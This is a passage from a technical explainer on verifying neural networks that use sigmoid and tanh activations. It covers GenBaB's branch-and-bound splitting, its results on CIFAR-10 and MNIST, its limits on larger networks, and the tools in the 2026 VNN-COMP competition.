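A few well-chosen constraints therefore helped more than many did. There is little evidence for this, however, since all the questions concern the same image. The table also does not show how many more proofs the method found, because a question counts as solved whether the method proves robustness or finds a counterexample.

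### Splitting the range of a smooth neuron

Branch and bound tightens loose lines by narrowing the input ranges. The verifier picks a neuron, splits its input range at a point p, and bounds the network once for inputs below p and once for inputs above it. If both bounds are positive, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier keeps splitting any unproved part until it has proved every part or runs out of time.

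For ReLU, the natural splitting point is zero. For tanh and sigmoid, a split reduces the error without removing it, and the best point is less obvious. For a tanh neuron with a range from −1 to 2, CROWN's lines enclose an area of 1.11 before splitting. (The areas below use the midpoint tangent wherever a part lies on one side of zero.)

| Splitting point | Total area of the two parts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
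| 0.5 (midpoint) | 0.35 |
| 0.86 | 0.25 |

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses the point that minimises this total area. It precomputes these points for a fine grid of l and u values and stores them in a table. Building the table takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 seconds for a tanh network, and GenBaB reuses it for every image.

GenBaB must also choose which neuron to split. Bounding the whole network for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates the result. During the first backward substitution, GenBaB saves a pair of linear functions of the image that bound each neuron's input. To score a candidate, it redraws the lines for that neuron's two narrower ranges and works out how the output bound depends on the neuron's input. It then replaces that input with the saved functions, which gives a bound in terms of the image without substituting through the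 earlier layers. An older score, designed for ReLU networks, stops at the neuron and ignores part of this dependence.

Shi and colleagues tested both choices on the 600 CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier, none of which plain CROWN could verify. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

| Method | Sigmoid (of 400) | Tanh (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lines, no splitting | 126 | 31 |
| Splitting at the midpoint, older score | 138 | 42 |
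| Splitting at the midpoint, new score | 193 | 58 |
| GenBaB (new score, stored splitting points) | 196 | 59 |

Choosing which neuron to split matters much more here than choosing where to split it. The new score adds 71 verified images in total, while the stored splitting points add only four, although they can reduce the enclosed area considerably. This may be because a verifier can correct a poor splitting point by splitting the larger part again, whereas splitting an unimportant neuron doubles the work for almost no benefit. Shmuel and Katz adapted the same score to choose the neurons for their joint constraints.

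GenBaB also works on networks that combine S-shaped activations with other operations. One benchmark checks a neural network's plans for an electric power grid, and its calculations include sigmoid, sine and multiplication. Attacks found a counterexample for one of its 23 properties. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting. The gain was smaller on an MNIST LSTM, a network for sequences that uses both sigmoid and tanh. Splitting raised the number of verified images from 82 to 84, out of 98 for which attacks found no counterexample.

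### Where the gains stall

Splitting verified no additional images on two of the eight MNIST networks, the 9 × 100 sigmoid and the 6 × 100 tanh. Shi and colleagues explain that the initial bounds on the remaining images are typically too loose, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

GenBaB makes this problem worse because, to save time, it updates only the range of the neuron it has just split and keeps the old ranges of all the others. A wide range in a late layer therefore stays wide until GenBaB splits that neuron too. The number of parts can double with each split, so 20 splits in a row could produce about a million. This growth is manageable when a handful of neurons cause most of the error, but not when hundreds contribute.

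GenBaB also verified fewer images on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 tanh networks with 100 neurons per layer, it verified 49 of the 100 selected images with four layers and 10 with six. On four-layer sigmoid networks, it verified 58 images with 100 neurons per layer and 24 with 500. König and colleagues searched for better tangent points on a CIFAR-10 sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, at ε = 0.0157. This raised the average bound on the margin from −17.8 to −16.2, but they still verified none of the 100 images.

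GenBaB leaves 181 of the 766 MNIST images undecided. The attacks may have missed adversarial examples for some of them, so a perfect verifier might prove fewer than 766 images robust. Shi and colleagues also point out that an earlier paper reported 96 verified images for Marabou on the 9 × 100 sigmoid network, although attacks succeed on all but 92. They conclude that the earlier result is probably not fully valid.

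### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. According to Kern and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The current version of α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB for activations other than ReLU.

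The overall ranking says little about how well tools handle sigmoid and tanh, because most of the benchmarks use ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues list the activation functions for 25 of the 30 benchmarks. Four of these contain sigmoid, always together with ReLU, and none contains tanh. The four, which include database components, the power-grid problem and object detection, account for 407 of the competition's 3,618 problems, or about 11%. Since the final score weights all benchmarks equally, a tool could do well overall while handling smooth activations poorly.

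SuperSimple is the entry closest to the original tools, and its developer built it as a deliberately basic baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and finally α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's bounding lines. It does not use branch and bound. It finished ninth of 13, partly because it attempted every benchmark, while several lower-ranked tools skipped more than half.

The runner-up, vibecheck, also tunes its lines in the style of α-CROWN, but only for ReLU. PyRAT, in third place, supports sigmoid and uses zonotopes, the same shapes DeepZ uses.

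No team entered DeepPoly or CNN-Cert under its own name, but α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple use DeepPoly's backward substitution, which is the same calculation as CROWN's. So do SLiR, which Kern and colleagues built into auto_LiRPA, and the tangent-point search by König and colleagues, which modifies CROWN. These methods replace the fixed rule for drawing the lines.
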